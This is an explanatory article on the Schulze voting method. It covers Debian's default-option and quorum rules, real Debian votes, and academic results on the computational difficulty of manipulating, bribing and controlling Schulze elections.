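Debian's constitution is a useful model for anyone drafting bylaws, because it combines the Schulze rule with safeguards that many organisations want. The current version, which Debian ratified in March 2022, puts a default option on almost every ballot (Debian, 2022). This option is now "None of the above", but for many years it was "Further Discussion" on most ballots. Voters rank the default option with the others. According to a note in the constitution, a voter finds the options ranked above it acceptable and those ranked below it unacceptable.

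The count has four steps:

1. Drop every option that too few voters rank above the default. The quorum is 3Q, where Q is half the square root of the number of developers.
2. Drop every option that does not beat the default by the required ratio. Most options need only a simple majority. Overriding the Technical Committee, which settles technical disputes, takes 2:1, and changing the constitution or a foundation document takes 3:1.
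3. Apply the Schwartz-set procedure to the remaining options, cancelling the weakest defeats as measured by winning votes.
4. If one option is left, it wins. If there are several, the person with the casting vote chooses among them.

The Project Leader has the casting vote when all developers vote, and the committee's chair has it when the committee votes. No one has a casting vote when the committee elects its chair, so a random draw settles any tie.

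The quorum is proportional to the square root of the number of developers, so it rises slowly as the project grows. It was 42.5 votes with 804 developers in 2003 and 48.5 votes with 1,045 developers in August 2026.

The 2003 text required an option to have more than three times as many votes as the default to meet a 3:1 requirement, so a vote of six to two in a committee of eight failed. An amendment in Debian's *vote 003* changed this to "greater or equal", and Debian's *General Resolution* of 2015 on the resolution procedure records that the amendment passed by 208 votes to 3.

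### What the safeguards break

The Schulze rule alone always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, but the first two steps can eliminate that option before the comparison begins. Voss gives an example with a quorum of 20 in *Quorum in the Debian Voting System*. Fifteen voters rank b first, a second and the default last. Ten rank a first, the default second and b last. Option b beats both a and the default by 15 votes to 10, but only 15 voters rank it above the default, so the quorum eliminates it and a wins.

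A supermajority requirement had the same effect in a real vote in 2008, on the release of a Debian version called Lenny. Debian's *vote 003 results* show that a proposal to allow proprietary firmware beat all six other options. It beat the default by 224 votes to 129 but needed a 3:1 majority, so the rule eliminated it. The option that won instead had therefore lost to it by at least 39 votes. Allbery (2014), in *Re: Debian's custom use of Condorcet and later-no-harm*, argued that in such cases it would be saner for the default to win than an option that a majority had rejected in favour of another.

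A simple majority requirement cannot eliminate a Condorcet winner, who always beats the default. But it can change which option wins in a cycle, as another of Voss's examples shows:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 15 | a, b, default |
| 13 | default, a, b |
| 11 | b, default, a |

Option a beats b by 28 to 11, b beats the default by 26 to 13, and the default beats a by 24 to 15. The Schulze rule on its own would discard the weakest of these defeats, the default's over a, and elect a. Debian's version eliminates a at the start for losing to the default, so b wins, even though 28 of the 39 voters prefer a to b.

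Eliminating an option that has no chance of winning can also change the result. In Voss's most elaborate example, 53 people vote with a quorum of 45. Options a, b and c form a cycle, and b wins. Another option, e, is excluded because only 44 voters rank it above the default. One more person then votes, ranking b first, followed by c, a and e, with the default last. This ballot gives e its 45th vote, so e now counts. Since a beats e by 38 to 11 and e beats b by 35 to 19, a now has a strong path to b, and a wins instead of b, the new voter's favourite. Without the quorum, a would have won both before and after the extra ballot.

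Even without the quorum, voters can get a worse result by turning out than by staying home, but the quorum creates new ways for this to happen. *Per-option quorum* (Voss 2011) points out that the quorum preserves monotonicity. Raising an option on existing ballots may help it reach the quorum and doesn't affect how the other options compare with the default.

Voss prefers a quorum for the vote as a whole, which would cancel the vote if too few people took part. This is also flawed, because if 19 people have voted for a and the quorum is 20, a supporter of b can stop a from winning by not voting. In large votes neither kind of quorum is likely to matter. In the August 2026 vote, even the least popular option had 144 votes over the default, about three times the requirement.

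The casting vote gives one person more influence than the other members only in a tie, but in a committee of eight it can decide the result.

### Ranking a rival below the default

In early 2014, Debian's Technical Committee had to choose a default init system, the program that starts the others when a computer boots. Four of its eight members preferred systemd and four preferred upstart. An early ballot combined this choice with the question of whether other software could require a particular init system. On 5 February, Jackson changed his vote to rank "further discussion" above every substantive option (Jackson 2014, *Bug#727708*).

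Towns (2014), in *Re: Bug#727708*, considered it tactical voting to use "further discussion", the default option, to block options other than one's favourite. Towns thought the default was for proposals that needed more work, and that using it to delay a decision until one's own side won was an abuse. Adrian Bunk replied that the constitution defines options ranked below the default as unacceptable to the voter. In a second *Re: Bug#727708* message, Towns (2014) answered that humans had drafted the constitution. Towns had already admitted that the rule makes the tactic effective, and had accepted some of the blame for that.

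They also disagreed about what the rule should do when the committee was evenly split. Suppose four members rank their favourite first, a compromise second, further discussion third and the other side's favourite last, and the other four do the reverse. Both favourites tie with further discussion, so Debian's rule eliminates them and the compromise wins. Without that elimination, the compromise and both favourites would tie and the chair would choose. Bunk thought the compromise gave each side what it cared about most. Towns thought eliminating both favourites was a fault in the rule if the low rankings were insincere, but acknowledged that nobody can tell from the ballots whether they are.

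After cancelling that vote, the committee held a simpler one, which also included openrc and the existing system, sysvinit. Towns's count in *Bug#727708* (2014) lists all eight ballots:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | systemd, upstart, openrc, sysvinit, further discussion |
| 1 | further discussion, upstart, systemd, openrc, sysvinit |
| 1 | upstart, systemd, openrc, further discussion, sysvinit |
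| 1 | further discussion, sysvinit, openrc, upstart, systemd |
| 1 | upstart, further discussion, systemd, openrc, sysvinit |

Sysvinit was eliminated because it only tied with "further discussion". Systemd and upstart each beat the remaining options and tied with each other, four votes to four. The chair, Bdale Garbee, used the casting vote in favour of systemd (Corbet, 2014, *The Debian technical committee vote concludes*).

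A single tactical ballot could have reversed this result. Systemd beat further discussion, the default option, by five votes to three. If the member who ranked upstart first and systemd second had moved further discussion up to second place, systemd would have tied with it four to four and dropped out. Upstart would then have won without a casting vote.

Later that month, Thue Janus Kristensen proposed comparing only the final winner with the default. Voters who ranked a rival below the default could then make further discussion win, but could not make their own favourite win by eliminating the rival early. Allbery supported the idea. In *Re: Debian's custom use of Condorcet and later-no-harm* (2014), Kristensen and Jackson compared their two versions of the fix, one of which would give the casting vote more power. The constitution still eliminates options before comparing them with one another.

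In a 2003 discussion, *Re: GRs, irrelevant amendments, and insincere voting*, one participant had already noted that strategic voters could do more harm to an option by ranking it below the default. In *About the "condorcet" votes*, Hertzog (2006) urged developers to rank an option below the default only if they thought it would hurt Debian. Ossipoff, who had originally recommended the Schulze rule to Debian, argued for a different Condorcet method, Schwartz Woodall, in *Norman Petry and I (Ossipoff) recommended CSSD* (2013).

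### A Debian vote with nine options

In August 2026, Debian developers voted on whether contributors could use large language models in their work for the project. Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026) record 425 ballots. The table below, from Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), shows how many voters ranked each row's option above each column's option.

| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
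|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban in the Social Contract | – | 111 | 88 | 118 | 115 | 108 | 95 | 92 | 144 |
| 2. Allow with conditions | 273 | – | 257 | 181 | 148 | 178 | 238 | 229 | 267 |
| 3. Reject as far as practical | 213 | 125 | – | 133 | 127 | 118 | 132 | 124 | 176 |
| 4. Accept for Debian work | 274 | 136 | 259 | – | 115 | 164 | 238 | 228 | 259 |
| 5. Responsible use | 287 | 203 | 272 | 232 | – | 210 | 251 | 244 | 281 |
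| 6. Cautious approach | 277 | 173 | 260 | 189 | 130 | – | 236 | 225 | 276 |
| 7. Created by humans | 230 | 149 | 193 | 150 | 139 | 133 | – | 148 | 213 |
| 8. Avoid, for the climate | 232 | 162 | 203 | 164 | 154 | 155 | 179 | – | 225 |
| 9. None of the above | 257 | 139 | 230 | 146 | 126 | 133 | 192 | 176 | – |

The first two steps use only the last column. Every option had far more than the 48.5 votes needed for the quorum. Option 1 would have changed the Social Contract, a foundation document, so it needed a 3:1 majority. It lost to the default by 144 votes to 257 and was eliminated. Option 3 needed only a simple majority, but it lost to the default by 176 to 230 and was also eliminated.

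Option 5 beats all six remaining options. Its closest contest is with option 2, which it beats by 203 votes to 148. The other 74 voters either ranked the two equal or left both off their ballots. The Schwartz set therefore contains only option 5, which wins without any defeats being cancelled. The resolution neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI and holds contributors responsible for whatever they submit.

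Eliminating options 1 and 3 made no difference, since option 5 beats them as well. The full table contains no cycle. In the order 5, 2, 6, 4, 8, 7, 9, 3, 1, each option beats every option after it.

Options 2, 4, 5 and 6 all allowed contributors to use AI tools, so they would have competed for the same supporters in a plurality vote. Ranked ballots let developers support more than one. Lucas Nussbaum, who proposed option 2, also seconded options 5 and 6.

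### How often majority cycles occur in practice

An organisation's choice among Condorcet methods matters only when there is no Condorcet winner.

Debian's published results show little sign of cycles. The majority preferences in the 2008 and 2026 tables each form a complete order, as do those in the table for a second vote on init systems, held among all developers in November 2014. According to Debian's *vote 003 results* (2014), the option "General Resolution is not required" beat every other option, the closest by 280 votes to 180. Electorama's *Debian 2021 General Resolution 001*, a recount of a vote on whether to make a statement about Richard Stallman, shows that the winner beat all seven other options. In the 2025 leadership election, the winner, Andreas Tille, was the only member of the Schwartz set (Debian, 2025).

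The committee's vote on init systems had no Condorcet winner, but only because systemd and upstart tied. Other Condorcet methods would have needed a tie-breaker too.

The Berlin Pirate Party's 2011 nomination is a clearer exception, since none of the three candidates in its Schwartz set can have beaten all the others. Ranked pairs would still have chosen the same winner as the Schulze rule, unless equal margins left a tie, because no outsider defeats a member of the Schwartz set and both rules drop the smallest defeat in a three-candidate cycle. The two rules can choose different winners only if the set has at least four members.

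According to a research summary from the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, virtually all real-world elections have a Condorcet winner. But complete rankings from political elections are scarce, and much of the research on cycles relies on simulations or on votes in private organisations. The evidence suggests that an organisation adopting the Schulze rule will seldom need its method for resolving cycles, but doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how often.

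### Filling several seats

Some organisations use the Schulze rule to fill several seats by electing the candidates at the top of the final ranking. Wikimedia filled three board seats this way in both 2009 and 2011. The result is not proportional, and a bare majority of voters can fill every seat.

Suppose 100 voters are filling three seats. Sixty of them rank the three candidates of party A above the three candidates of party B, and forty do the reverse. Every A candidate beats every B candidate by 60 votes to 40, so the A candidates rank above the B candidates and win all three seats. Party A would also win every seat if it had 51 supporters and party B had 49. The single transferable vote would give party A two seats and party B one in the 60–40 election.

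Clone independence, which is a protection in single-seat elections, makes this worse. No other candidate can rank between clones, so if the winner has two clones, they take second and third place. With three seats to fill, a party that can win one seat can win all three by nominating clones.

For elections with several seats, Schulze has developed a proportional method called Schulze STV, along with a related method for producing a proportional ranking.

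## Changing the result by false votes

Two late voters join the 45-voter election, which e was winning. Both truly prefer the candidates in the order a e c b d. If they vote that way, e still wins. If they both submit a d c e b instead, a wins alone, so they get their first choice instead of their second.

| Comparison | Margin before | Two honest ballots | Two false ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over c | 7 | 9 | 9 |
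| a over d | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| b over a | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| b over d | 21 | 23 | 19 |
| c over b | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| c over e | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| d over c | 11 | 9 | 13 |
| e over a | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| e over b | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| e over d | 17 | 19 | 15 |

With honest ballots, a and c each beat e by only 1, so no path to e is stronger than 1. Candidate e has a path of strength 3 to a, through b, and stronger paths to the others. The false ballots raise c's margin over e to 5. The path a → d → c → e then has margins of 17, 13 and 5, so S(a,e) is 5. Only b still beats a, by 3, so no path to a is stronger than 3.

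Voting theorists call this tactic burying, which means ranking a strong rival lower than one honestly would. These two voters also move d, their least favourite, up to second place, but a smaller lie would have worked. The ballot a c e b d, which only swaps c and e, also gives c a win of 5 over e, and a beats c directly by 9. If only one of the two voters lies, a and e tie.

### One voter

A single ballot changes any path strength by at most 1, and the strengths in an election are all even or all odd. If a rival's path to candidate p is stronger than p's path to that rival, it is stronger by at least 2, and one more ballot can at best produce a tie. So a single voter can make p the only winner only if p is already among the winners when everyone else's ballots are counted.

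The other half of the argument is resolvability, which guarantees that for any tied winner there is a ballot that makes that candidate the only winner. Parkes and Xia, who credit Schulze with pointing out this connection, used it to design a polynomial-time algorithm. The manipulator counts the election without their own ballot. If p is among the winners, they construct the ballot that breaks the tie for p, and otherwise they give up.

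In the eight-voter election, neither voter who ranks the candidates c a b can make c win alone, because the other seven ballots leave a and b as the winners. With the two late voters, one false vote can make another effective. If the first votes honestly, e's path to a has strength 4 and a's path to e has strength 2, so the second cannot make a the only winner. If the first votes falsely, both paths have strength 4, and the second can break the tie.

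### Stopping a candidate from winning

Destructive manipulation is easy for a coalition of any size. Parkes and Xia proved that M manipulators can stop p from winning alone exactly when some rival q satisfies

S(q,p) ≥ S(p,q) − 2M.

The condition is necessary because M ballots can add at most M to one strength and take at most M from the other. To show that it is sufficient, Parkes and Xia gave an algorithm that finds the ballots:

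1. Among the rivals who satisfy the condition, choose the q with the strongest path to p. Call the strength of that path k, and pick one such path.
2. If q's path to p is already at least as strong as p's path to q, every manipulator ranks the candidates on the chosen path in order, ending with p. This adds M to q's path, and p's path to q cannot gain more than that.
3. Otherwise, find the last candidate f on the chosen path for whom S(f,p) = k and S(p,f) ≤ k + 2M.
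4. Form a group consisting of f and everyone whose path to f is stronger than p's. Every manipulator ranks this group first. Below it, they rank the candidates who follow f on the chosen path in order, ending with p. Anyone else can go anywhere below the group.

Every path from p to f must enter the group through an arrow no stronger than S(p,f), since otherwise the candidate at the start of that arrow would also belong to the group. The ballots weaken all these arrows by M, so every path from p to f now has strength at most k + M. They also strengthen every arrow on the path from f to p by M, so that path now has strength at least k + M. Therefore p's strongest path to f is no longer stronger than f's strongest path to p, and p cannot be the only winner.

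The instructions in step 4 could contradict each other only if a candidate g who comes after f on the chosen path also belonged to the group. If S(p,g) were at most k + 2M, g would satisfy the condition in step 1, so its path to p could not be stronger than k. It could not be weaker either, since g lies on the chosen path, so step 3 would have picked g instead of f. S(p,g) is therefore greater than k + 2M, and so greater than S(p,f). If g were in the group, its path to f would also be stronger than S(p,f). Joining the path from p to g with the path from g to f would then give p a stronger path to f than its strongest one, which is impossible.

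In the 45-voter election, e's strongest path to a has strength 5 and a's strongest path to e has strength 3, so one extra ballot is enough to stop e from winning alone. The chosen path is a → c → e. Step 3 picks a because e's path to c, at strength 11, is too strong. Nobody's path to a is stronger than e's, so the group contains only a. The ballot must rank a first and c above e, as a c e b d does, and it produces a tie at strength 4. To stop e from winning at all, a's path to e must be strictly stronger than e's path to a, which takes two manipulators.

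An election officer can use the same test to decide whether late ballots could change the result. M outstanding ballots cannot change it if the sole winner's lead in path strength over every rival is greater than 2M. Candidate e's leads over a, b, c and d are 2, 8, 8 and 14, so an officer waiting for a single postal ballot could not yet declare e the sole winner. Condorcet winners are usually much safer. In Debian's vote of August 2026, the winner's narrowest victory was by 55 votes, so it would still have beaten every other option if any 54 additional voters had taken part.

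### Two voters who need opposite things

Making p win is harder to plan for two voters than for one. Parkes and Xia show why with four candidates and these margins:

| Comparison | Margin |
|---|---|
| a over b | 10 |
| c over b | 10 |
| d over c | 8 |
| b over d | 6 |
| c over a | 4 |
| a over d | 0 |

Candidate a is winning, and two manipulators want c to win alone. Candidate c trails a by 4 to 6 and d by 6 to 8. The manipulators' two ballots can shift each comparison by up to 4, so c looks able to beat both.

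The manipulators should rank c first, which raises c's win over a to 6 and cuts d's win over c to 6. But a still has the path a → b → d → c, and both manipulators must rank d above b to bring that path's strength below 6. c's best path to d is c → b → d, and both must rank b above d to bring this path's strength above 6. These rankings conflict, so the manipulators can make c beat either a or d, but not both.

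A third ally solves the problem. If all three vote c b d a, c's path to d has strength 9 and c's path to a has strength 7, while no path to c is stronger than 5.

The same conflict stops a lone voter who would accept a tie. If the voter ranks c first, c's path to a has strength 5 and d's path to c has strength 7. To tie with a, c needs b's win over d to fall to 5, but to tie with d, c needs that win to rise to 7. Menton and Singh write that one manipulator can make a candidate tie whenever no rival leads by more than 2. This election is a counterexample, since a and d each lead c by exactly 2.

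*Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2013) had already shown with a five-candidate example that a lead of at most 2 is not enough. The paper also links the two versions of the problem to different tie-breaking rules. If ties go against the manipulators, their candidate must win alone, and a single voter can use resolvability. But if ties go in their favour, their candidate only has to join the tie, and resolvability no longer solves the problem.

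### Planning a coalition's ballots

Gaspers and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for any number of manipulators. They first proved that if a coalition can make a candidate one of the winners, it can do so with identical ballots.

If the manipulators can make p win with a mixture of ballots, they can also do it by all casting the resolvability ballot for p, constructed from the original final count. They then all support every arrow on p's strongest paths, so none of those paths becomes weaker. For any rival x, the ballot puts at the top p and every candidate whose path to p was stronger than x's. By the same argument as in the proof of resolvability, x's path to p then cannot become stronger, so p still wins.

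This leaves only one ranking to find, but the construction requires the path strengths after the manipulation, which the manipulators don't know in advance. The algorithm works with upper bounds instead. For each rival x it keeps a number U(x), such that x's path to p cannot be stronger than U(x) in any successful manipulation. The bound starts at S(x,p) + M, and three rules lower it:

- **Rule 1.** For p to win, p's path to x must be at least as strong as x's path to p. So U(x) cannot exceed S(p,x) + M.
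- **Rule 2.** Remove every arrow that would be weaker than U(x) even if all the manipulators supported it, and every rival y with U(y) below U(x). If p can no longer reach x, lower U(x) by 2.
- **Rule 3.** Suppose that x's margin over y would be greater than U(x) even if all the manipulators ranked y above x. Then U(y) cannot exceed U(x), since x could otherwise reach p through y by a path stronger than its own bound.

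Rule 2 removes the rivals with smaller bounds for a similar reason. If x had a path to p of strength U(x), and p had an equally strong path to x through such a rival y, then y could reach p through x with that strength, which would exceed y's bound.

The algorithm repeats the rules until nothing changes. If some U(x) is then lower than S(x,p) − M, the manipulators cannot succeed, because they would have to weaken x's path by more than M. Otherwise they can succeed, and the algorithm builds their common ballot from the top down, starting with p. At each step, it considers the unranked candidates with the highest bound. It adds one whom some ranked candidate can reach by an arrow at least as strong as that bound when all the manipulators support the arrow.

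The next table applies this to the four-candidate election, where the manipulators want c to be among the winners.

| Stage | One manipulator: a, b, d | Two manipulators: a, b, d |
|---|---|---|
| Starting bounds | 7, 7, 9 | 8, 8, 10 |
| After rule 1 | 5, 7, 7 | 6, 8, 8 |
| After rule 3, because a beats b heavily | 5, 5, 7 | 6, 6, 8 |
| After rule 2, applied to d | 5, 5, 5 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Lowest strengths the manipulators could achieve | 5, 5, 7 | 4, 4, 6 |

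One manipulator fails because the strength of d's path to c would have to fall to 5, but a single vote cannot bring it below 7. Two manipulators can succeed by both voting c b d a, which leaves a and c tied for first place.

Gaspers and colleagues run the same algorithm with M − 1 manipulators to find out whether M manipulators can make p win alone. If p can be a tied winner with M − 1, resolvability guarantees that the last manipulator can break the tie in p's favor. If p wins alone with M, it leads every rival by at least 2, so it is still at least level with everyone after one manipulator's ballot is removed. In the example, likewise, c needs two manipulators to tie and three to win alone.

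### Voters with different weights

In some organisations, members have different numbers of votes, as shareholders do. The argument for identical ballots still works, so the manipulators can act as a single bloc with their combined weight. But rule 2 lowers a bound by only 2 at a time, so with weights in the billions it might need billions of steps, even though each weight takes only about ten digits to write down. Gaspers and colleagues therefore had a polynomial-time method for weighted elections only if the number of candidates was fixed, because the manipulators can then try every possible common ballot.

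*A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting* (Müller and Kosub, 2018) removed this restriction by replacing rule 2. The new rule caps the arrow from y to z at the smaller of U(z) and the arrow's margin plus the manipulators' total weight. It then finds the strongest path from p to x under these caps and lowers U(x) to that strength in one step. Every bound now equals some margin plus the total weight, so with m candidates each bound can change only about m² times, however large the weights are. The method covers both winning alone and winning in a tie, and takes time proportional to m⁵ once the margins are known. Müller had reduced this to m³ in an earlier thesis. Müller and Kosub add that Parkes and Xia's destructive algorithm also works with weights, so none of these manipulation problems is NP-hard for the Schulze rule unless P equals NP.

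The Schulze rule's closest rivals are harder to manipulate. Minimax is easy for a single manipulator but NP-hard for a coalition. Ranked pairs is NP-hard even for one manipulator, whether the aim is to elect a candidate or to stop one. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* shows that when votes are weighted, constructive manipulation of ranked pairs by a coalition is NP-complete with as few as five candidates but easy with four. Parkes and Xia cite this kind of difference in difficulty as a reason to use ranked pairs in practice.

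### Do manipulators ever need different ballots?

Menton and Singh agree that identical ballots are enough to make p one of the winners, but they claim that two manipulators sometimes have to vote differently to make p win alone. In the example they sketch, only candidate d can obtain a stronger path against candidate a. Everyone else, including p, can at best tie with a. The manipulators need to leave the margin between two other candidates, b and c, unchanged, so one ranks b above c and the other ranks c above b. They say d then eliminates a, and p wins alone.

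In the example, p cannot be the only winner, because p only ties with a in path strength. The relation "has a stronger path against" is transitive, so every loser has some winner with the stronger path against them. A sole winner must therefore have the stronger path against every rival, including a.

The fixed-parameter paper repeated the claim and described the result about identical ballots as potentially fragile. But whenever a coalition can make p the sole winner, Müller and Kosub's algorithm produces a single ballot that every member can cast to achieve this. The proof by Gaspers and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It shows that switching to the common ballot never weakens p's paths or strengthens a rival's path to p, so if p led every rival before the switch, it still does afterwards.

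Parkes and Xia's destructive algorithm also gives every manipulator the same ballot, so a faction that wants to manipulate a Schulze election only has to send its members one ranking.

### What the manipulators need to know

All these algorithms assume that the manipulators know how everyone else votes, but the pairwise counts are enough, since the algorithms use nothing else. The two late voters could have planned their false ballots from the first column of the table at the start of this section. An organisation that publishes pairwise totals while voting is still open gives manipulators all the information they need.

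*The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (2014) defends the assumption of full knowledge by arguing that a manipulation problem that is hard with complete information is also hard when some votes are uncertain. That is a good reason to use the assumption in hardness proofs, but it doesn't help to interpret the results for the Schulze rule, which show that manipulation is easy. A fast method that requires knowing all the margins may be of little use to voters who have to guess them.

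Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, studied a single voter with incomplete knowledge of the other votes. This voter lies only if the false ballot never gives a worse result than the honest one, whatever the unknown votes are, and sometimes gives a better one. They proved that under any Condorcet method, including the Schulze rule, a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no such lie available.

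The reason is easy to see when the number of other voters is even. A false ballot must reverse at least one pair, say by ranking y above x when the voter prefers x. The other voters might all rank x and y in the top two places and split evenly between them. The honest ballot would then make x the Condorcet winner, while the false ballot would elect y. The voter cannot rule this out, so the false ballot is risky. The two late voters in the opening example took no such risk because they knew the margins.

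Between these extremes, a voter may know most of each ballot but not the order of a few candidates. Conitzer and colleagues showed that finding a safe lie is then NP-hard for several rules, including minimax, that are easy to manipulate with full information. For minimax and the Borda count, which awards points by rank, four unknown pairs per ballot are enough to make the problem NP-hard. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) reports similar results for coalitions. Conitzer and colleagues did not analyse the Schulze rule in this setting, so the minimax result only suggests that the same holds for Schulze. They conclude that limiting what voters know about one another's ballots is a promising defence. For a Schulze election, that means keeping the pairwise counts secret until voting closes.

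Limited information can still help a voter who is willing to take a risk. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to cast false ballots in simulated elections with 3 to 6 candidates and 5 to 21 voters. Each network received one voter's preferences and some information about the election, such as the first-place totals, the margins or the winners under honest voting. It had to choose a ranking that would improve the result for that voter on average.

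In two of the three models used to generate the elections, large enough networks learned to gain by voting falsely under all eight rules tested, even when given only the winner of each pairwise comparison. Adding the size of the margins helped substantially only against the Borda count and a method that falls back on it. In the third model, which places voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks could not gain against minimax or Split Cycle, the two most resistant rules overall. Against these two rules, information about only who would win under honest votes was almost worthless or even harmful.

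Holliday and colleagues did not test the Schulze rule. Its close agreement with minimax in random elections suggests that it would also be fairly resistant to manipulation, but their results for Stable Voting are a reason for caution. Like the Schulze rule, Stable Voting always chooses from among the Split Cycle winners and leaves fewer ties. With six candidates and 11 voters, the networks could barely profit from manipulating it, but they did better with 10 voters, when pairwise ties are possible and a single ballot has more power to break them.

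## Buying, adding and removing votes

Manipulators control only their own ballots, while a briber or an election chair can choose among other people's. Having to make that choice makes their attacks hard to plan.

In bribery, the attacker may change up to k ballots, whether by paying party members for their votes or by hacking a voting machine. In control by adding voters, the chair knows how each person on a list of unregistered voters would vote and may register up to k of them. A party executive does this when it runs a membership drive in friendly branches just before a leadership election. Parkes and Xia equate control by adding voters with false-name manipulation, in which one person votes under several identities.

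In control by deleting voters, the chair may remove up to k voters, for example by striking off members in hostile branches who are behind with their dues. In control by replacing voters, the chair must add one voter for each one removed. This applies when the size of the electorate is fixed, as at a party congress where the executive can substitute some of the 200 delegates. In a related problem, the number of voters to add and the number to delete are each set in advance, and the chair must meet both exactly.

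All these attacks are NP-hard to plan against the Schulze rule, whether they are constructive or destructive and whether or not a tie counts as winning. Parkes and Xia proved this for bribery and for adding and deleting votes. Their proof covers destructive control by deleting votes, although the paper's introduction still lists that case as open. Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues (2024) proved the same for replacing voters and for adding or deleting an exact number of voters, in *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections*. The same attacks are also NP-hard to plan against ranked pairs.

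### A hardness proof in full

The proof by Maushagen and colleagues starts from an NP-complete problem called Restricted Exact Cover by 3-Sets. The input is a set B of 3s elements and a list of 3s triples of these elements, with each element appearing in exactly three triples. The question is whether some s of the triples form an exact cover, meaning that together they contain every element exactly once.

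The reduction turns each element into a candidate and adds two more, p and w. The chair wants p to win, or w to lose, and may replace up to s voters. With H standing for an even number much larger than s, the margins are:

| Comparison | Margin |
|---|---|
| p over w | H |
| each element b over p | H + 4s − 2 |
| w over each element b | far more than H + 4s |
| one element over another | close to zero |

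Candidate w is the only winner because w has a path to p through any b of strength H + 4s − 2, while p's path to w has strength only H.

The election includes s ballots that rank w first, then all of B, then p. McGarvey's pairs of ballots produce the other margins. For each triple T, the chair also has one spare voter, who ranks the three members of T first, then p, then the rest of B, then w.

Suppose that the chair replaces r voters, and that b stands above p on k of the added ballots. Removing a ballot improves p's margin against any rival by at most 1, and removing one that ranks w first and p last does so against everyone at once. Each added ballot improves p's margin against w by 1. It also improves p's margin against b by 1, unless b belongs to the triple, in which case p loses 1. After the replacements:

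- p beats w by at most H + 2r.
- b beats p by at least H + 4s − 2 − 2r + 2k.

Every element beats p, so p can reach w only by the direct arrow. For p to draw level with w, that arrow must be at least as strong as each b's arrow to p, which requires

k ≤ 2(r − s) + 1.

If r is less than s, the right-hand side is negative, which is impossible. The chair must therefore replace exactly s voters, and no element can appear in more than one of the chosen triples. Since the s triples have 3s entries and there are 3s elements, each element appears exactly once, so the triples form an exact cover.

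Conversely, if the chair has an exact cover, p's margin over w and every b's margin over p all equal H + 2s, so p ties with w for first place. No other candidate defeats w, because w's margin over each b is far larger than the strength of any path from b back to w.

This proves that it is hard to make p one of the winners and hard to stop w from winning alone. For the other winner model, we can lower each b's margin over p by 2, to H + 4s − 4. An exact cover then makes p the sole winner, while any other choice leaves w at least tied. Maushagen and colleagues subtract 3 instead of 4, but that would mix odd and even margins in one election, which is impossible when ballots have no ties. The same election also proves the result when the chair must add exactly s voters and delete exactly s.

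### An example with six spare voters

An example with s = 2 has six elements, 1 to 6, and six triples: 123, 456, 124, 135, 256 and 346. Each element appears three times, and the only exact cover is 123 with 456. Suppose p beats w by 10, each element beats p by 16, and w beats each element by 30. McGarvey's method can produce these margins with 266 ballots, two of which rank w first and p last, if the small margins those two create between elements are kept.

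The chair removes those two ballots and adds two spare voters:

| Comparison | Before | After adding 123 and 456 | After adding 123 and 346 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p over w | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 6 over p | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 over p | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 over p | 16 | 14 | 12 |

With the exact cover, the paths between p and w have strength 14 in both directions, so the two tie. With 123 and 346, both new ballots rank element 3 above p, so w keeps a path of strength 16 through element 3 and is the only winner. Doing better against element 5 does not help p.

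There are 15 ways to choose two spare voters here, so the chair can try them all. With 60 triples and 20 replacements, there are about 4.2 quadrillion ways to choose.

### Why buying votes is harder than casting false ones

A coalition of manipulators can find its best common ballot in polynomial time. A briber who has already decided which k voters to pay faces the same problem, since the other ballots are fixed and the briber can fill in the k new ones in any way. The difficulty of bribery therefore comes from choosing which voters to pay.

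Parkes and Xia point out that destructive bribery is therefore easy if k is bounded by a constant. For each group of k ballots, the briber removes the group and runs the manipulation algorithm on the rest. Gaspers and colleagues found an algorithm for constructive manipulation, so the same approach works for constructive bribery. With 1,000 voters and two bribes there are 499,500 groups to try, but with ten bribes there are more than 260 sextillion.

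The choice of voters matters because the margins a bribe changes depend on the voter's original ballot. In Parkes and Xia's reduction, the briber wants c to overtake d, and q element candidates stand between them. For each triple of elements, one voter ranks d first, then the elements outside the triple, then c, then the triple. Paying this voter to put c first improves c's margin by 2 against d and each element outside the triple, but not against the three elements already below c. The briber can pay q/3 voters, and c can go without this gain at most once against each element. The bribed voters' triples must therefore form an exact cover.

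The other ballots in the election can also be bought, so the proof has to make them not worth buying. Parkes and Xia rank c in roughly the upper half of each one. Buying such a ballot gains nothing against the elements already below c, and there are more than three of these in all but the smallest puzzles. They use the same method for deleting voters.

Their sketch needs one correction for destructive bribery. In it, d beats each element by 2q, but a briber who moves d to the bottom of the purchased ballots can reduce those margins enough for c to tie with d without an exact cover. Setting the margins to 4q prevents this.

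Voters with identical ballots are interchangeable, so a briber facing three candidates only has to decide how many voters to buy from each of six groups. These attacks are therefore easier when there are few candidates, as *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* proves in general.

The exact-cover proof also depends on ballots being indivisible. Each element belongs to three triples, so if the chair could add a third of each spare voter, every element would be covered exactly once and the attack would succeed on every input. A larger electorate has much the same effect. If there are three copies of every ballot, including the spare ones, and the chair may replace 3s voters, adding one copy of each spare ballot puts p level with w whether or not an exact cover exists.

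In *Continuous Computational Social Choice*, Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026) modelled the electorate as a continuous mass of voters. Bribing or deleting voters to produce a Condorcet winner is NP-complete with whole voters but takes polynomial time in their model. Some attacks stay hard, such as changing Borda results when each swap of two candidates on a ballot has its own price. They did not analyse the Schulze rule, so it is unknown whether hardness can be proved for it in the continuous model.

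### The margin of victory

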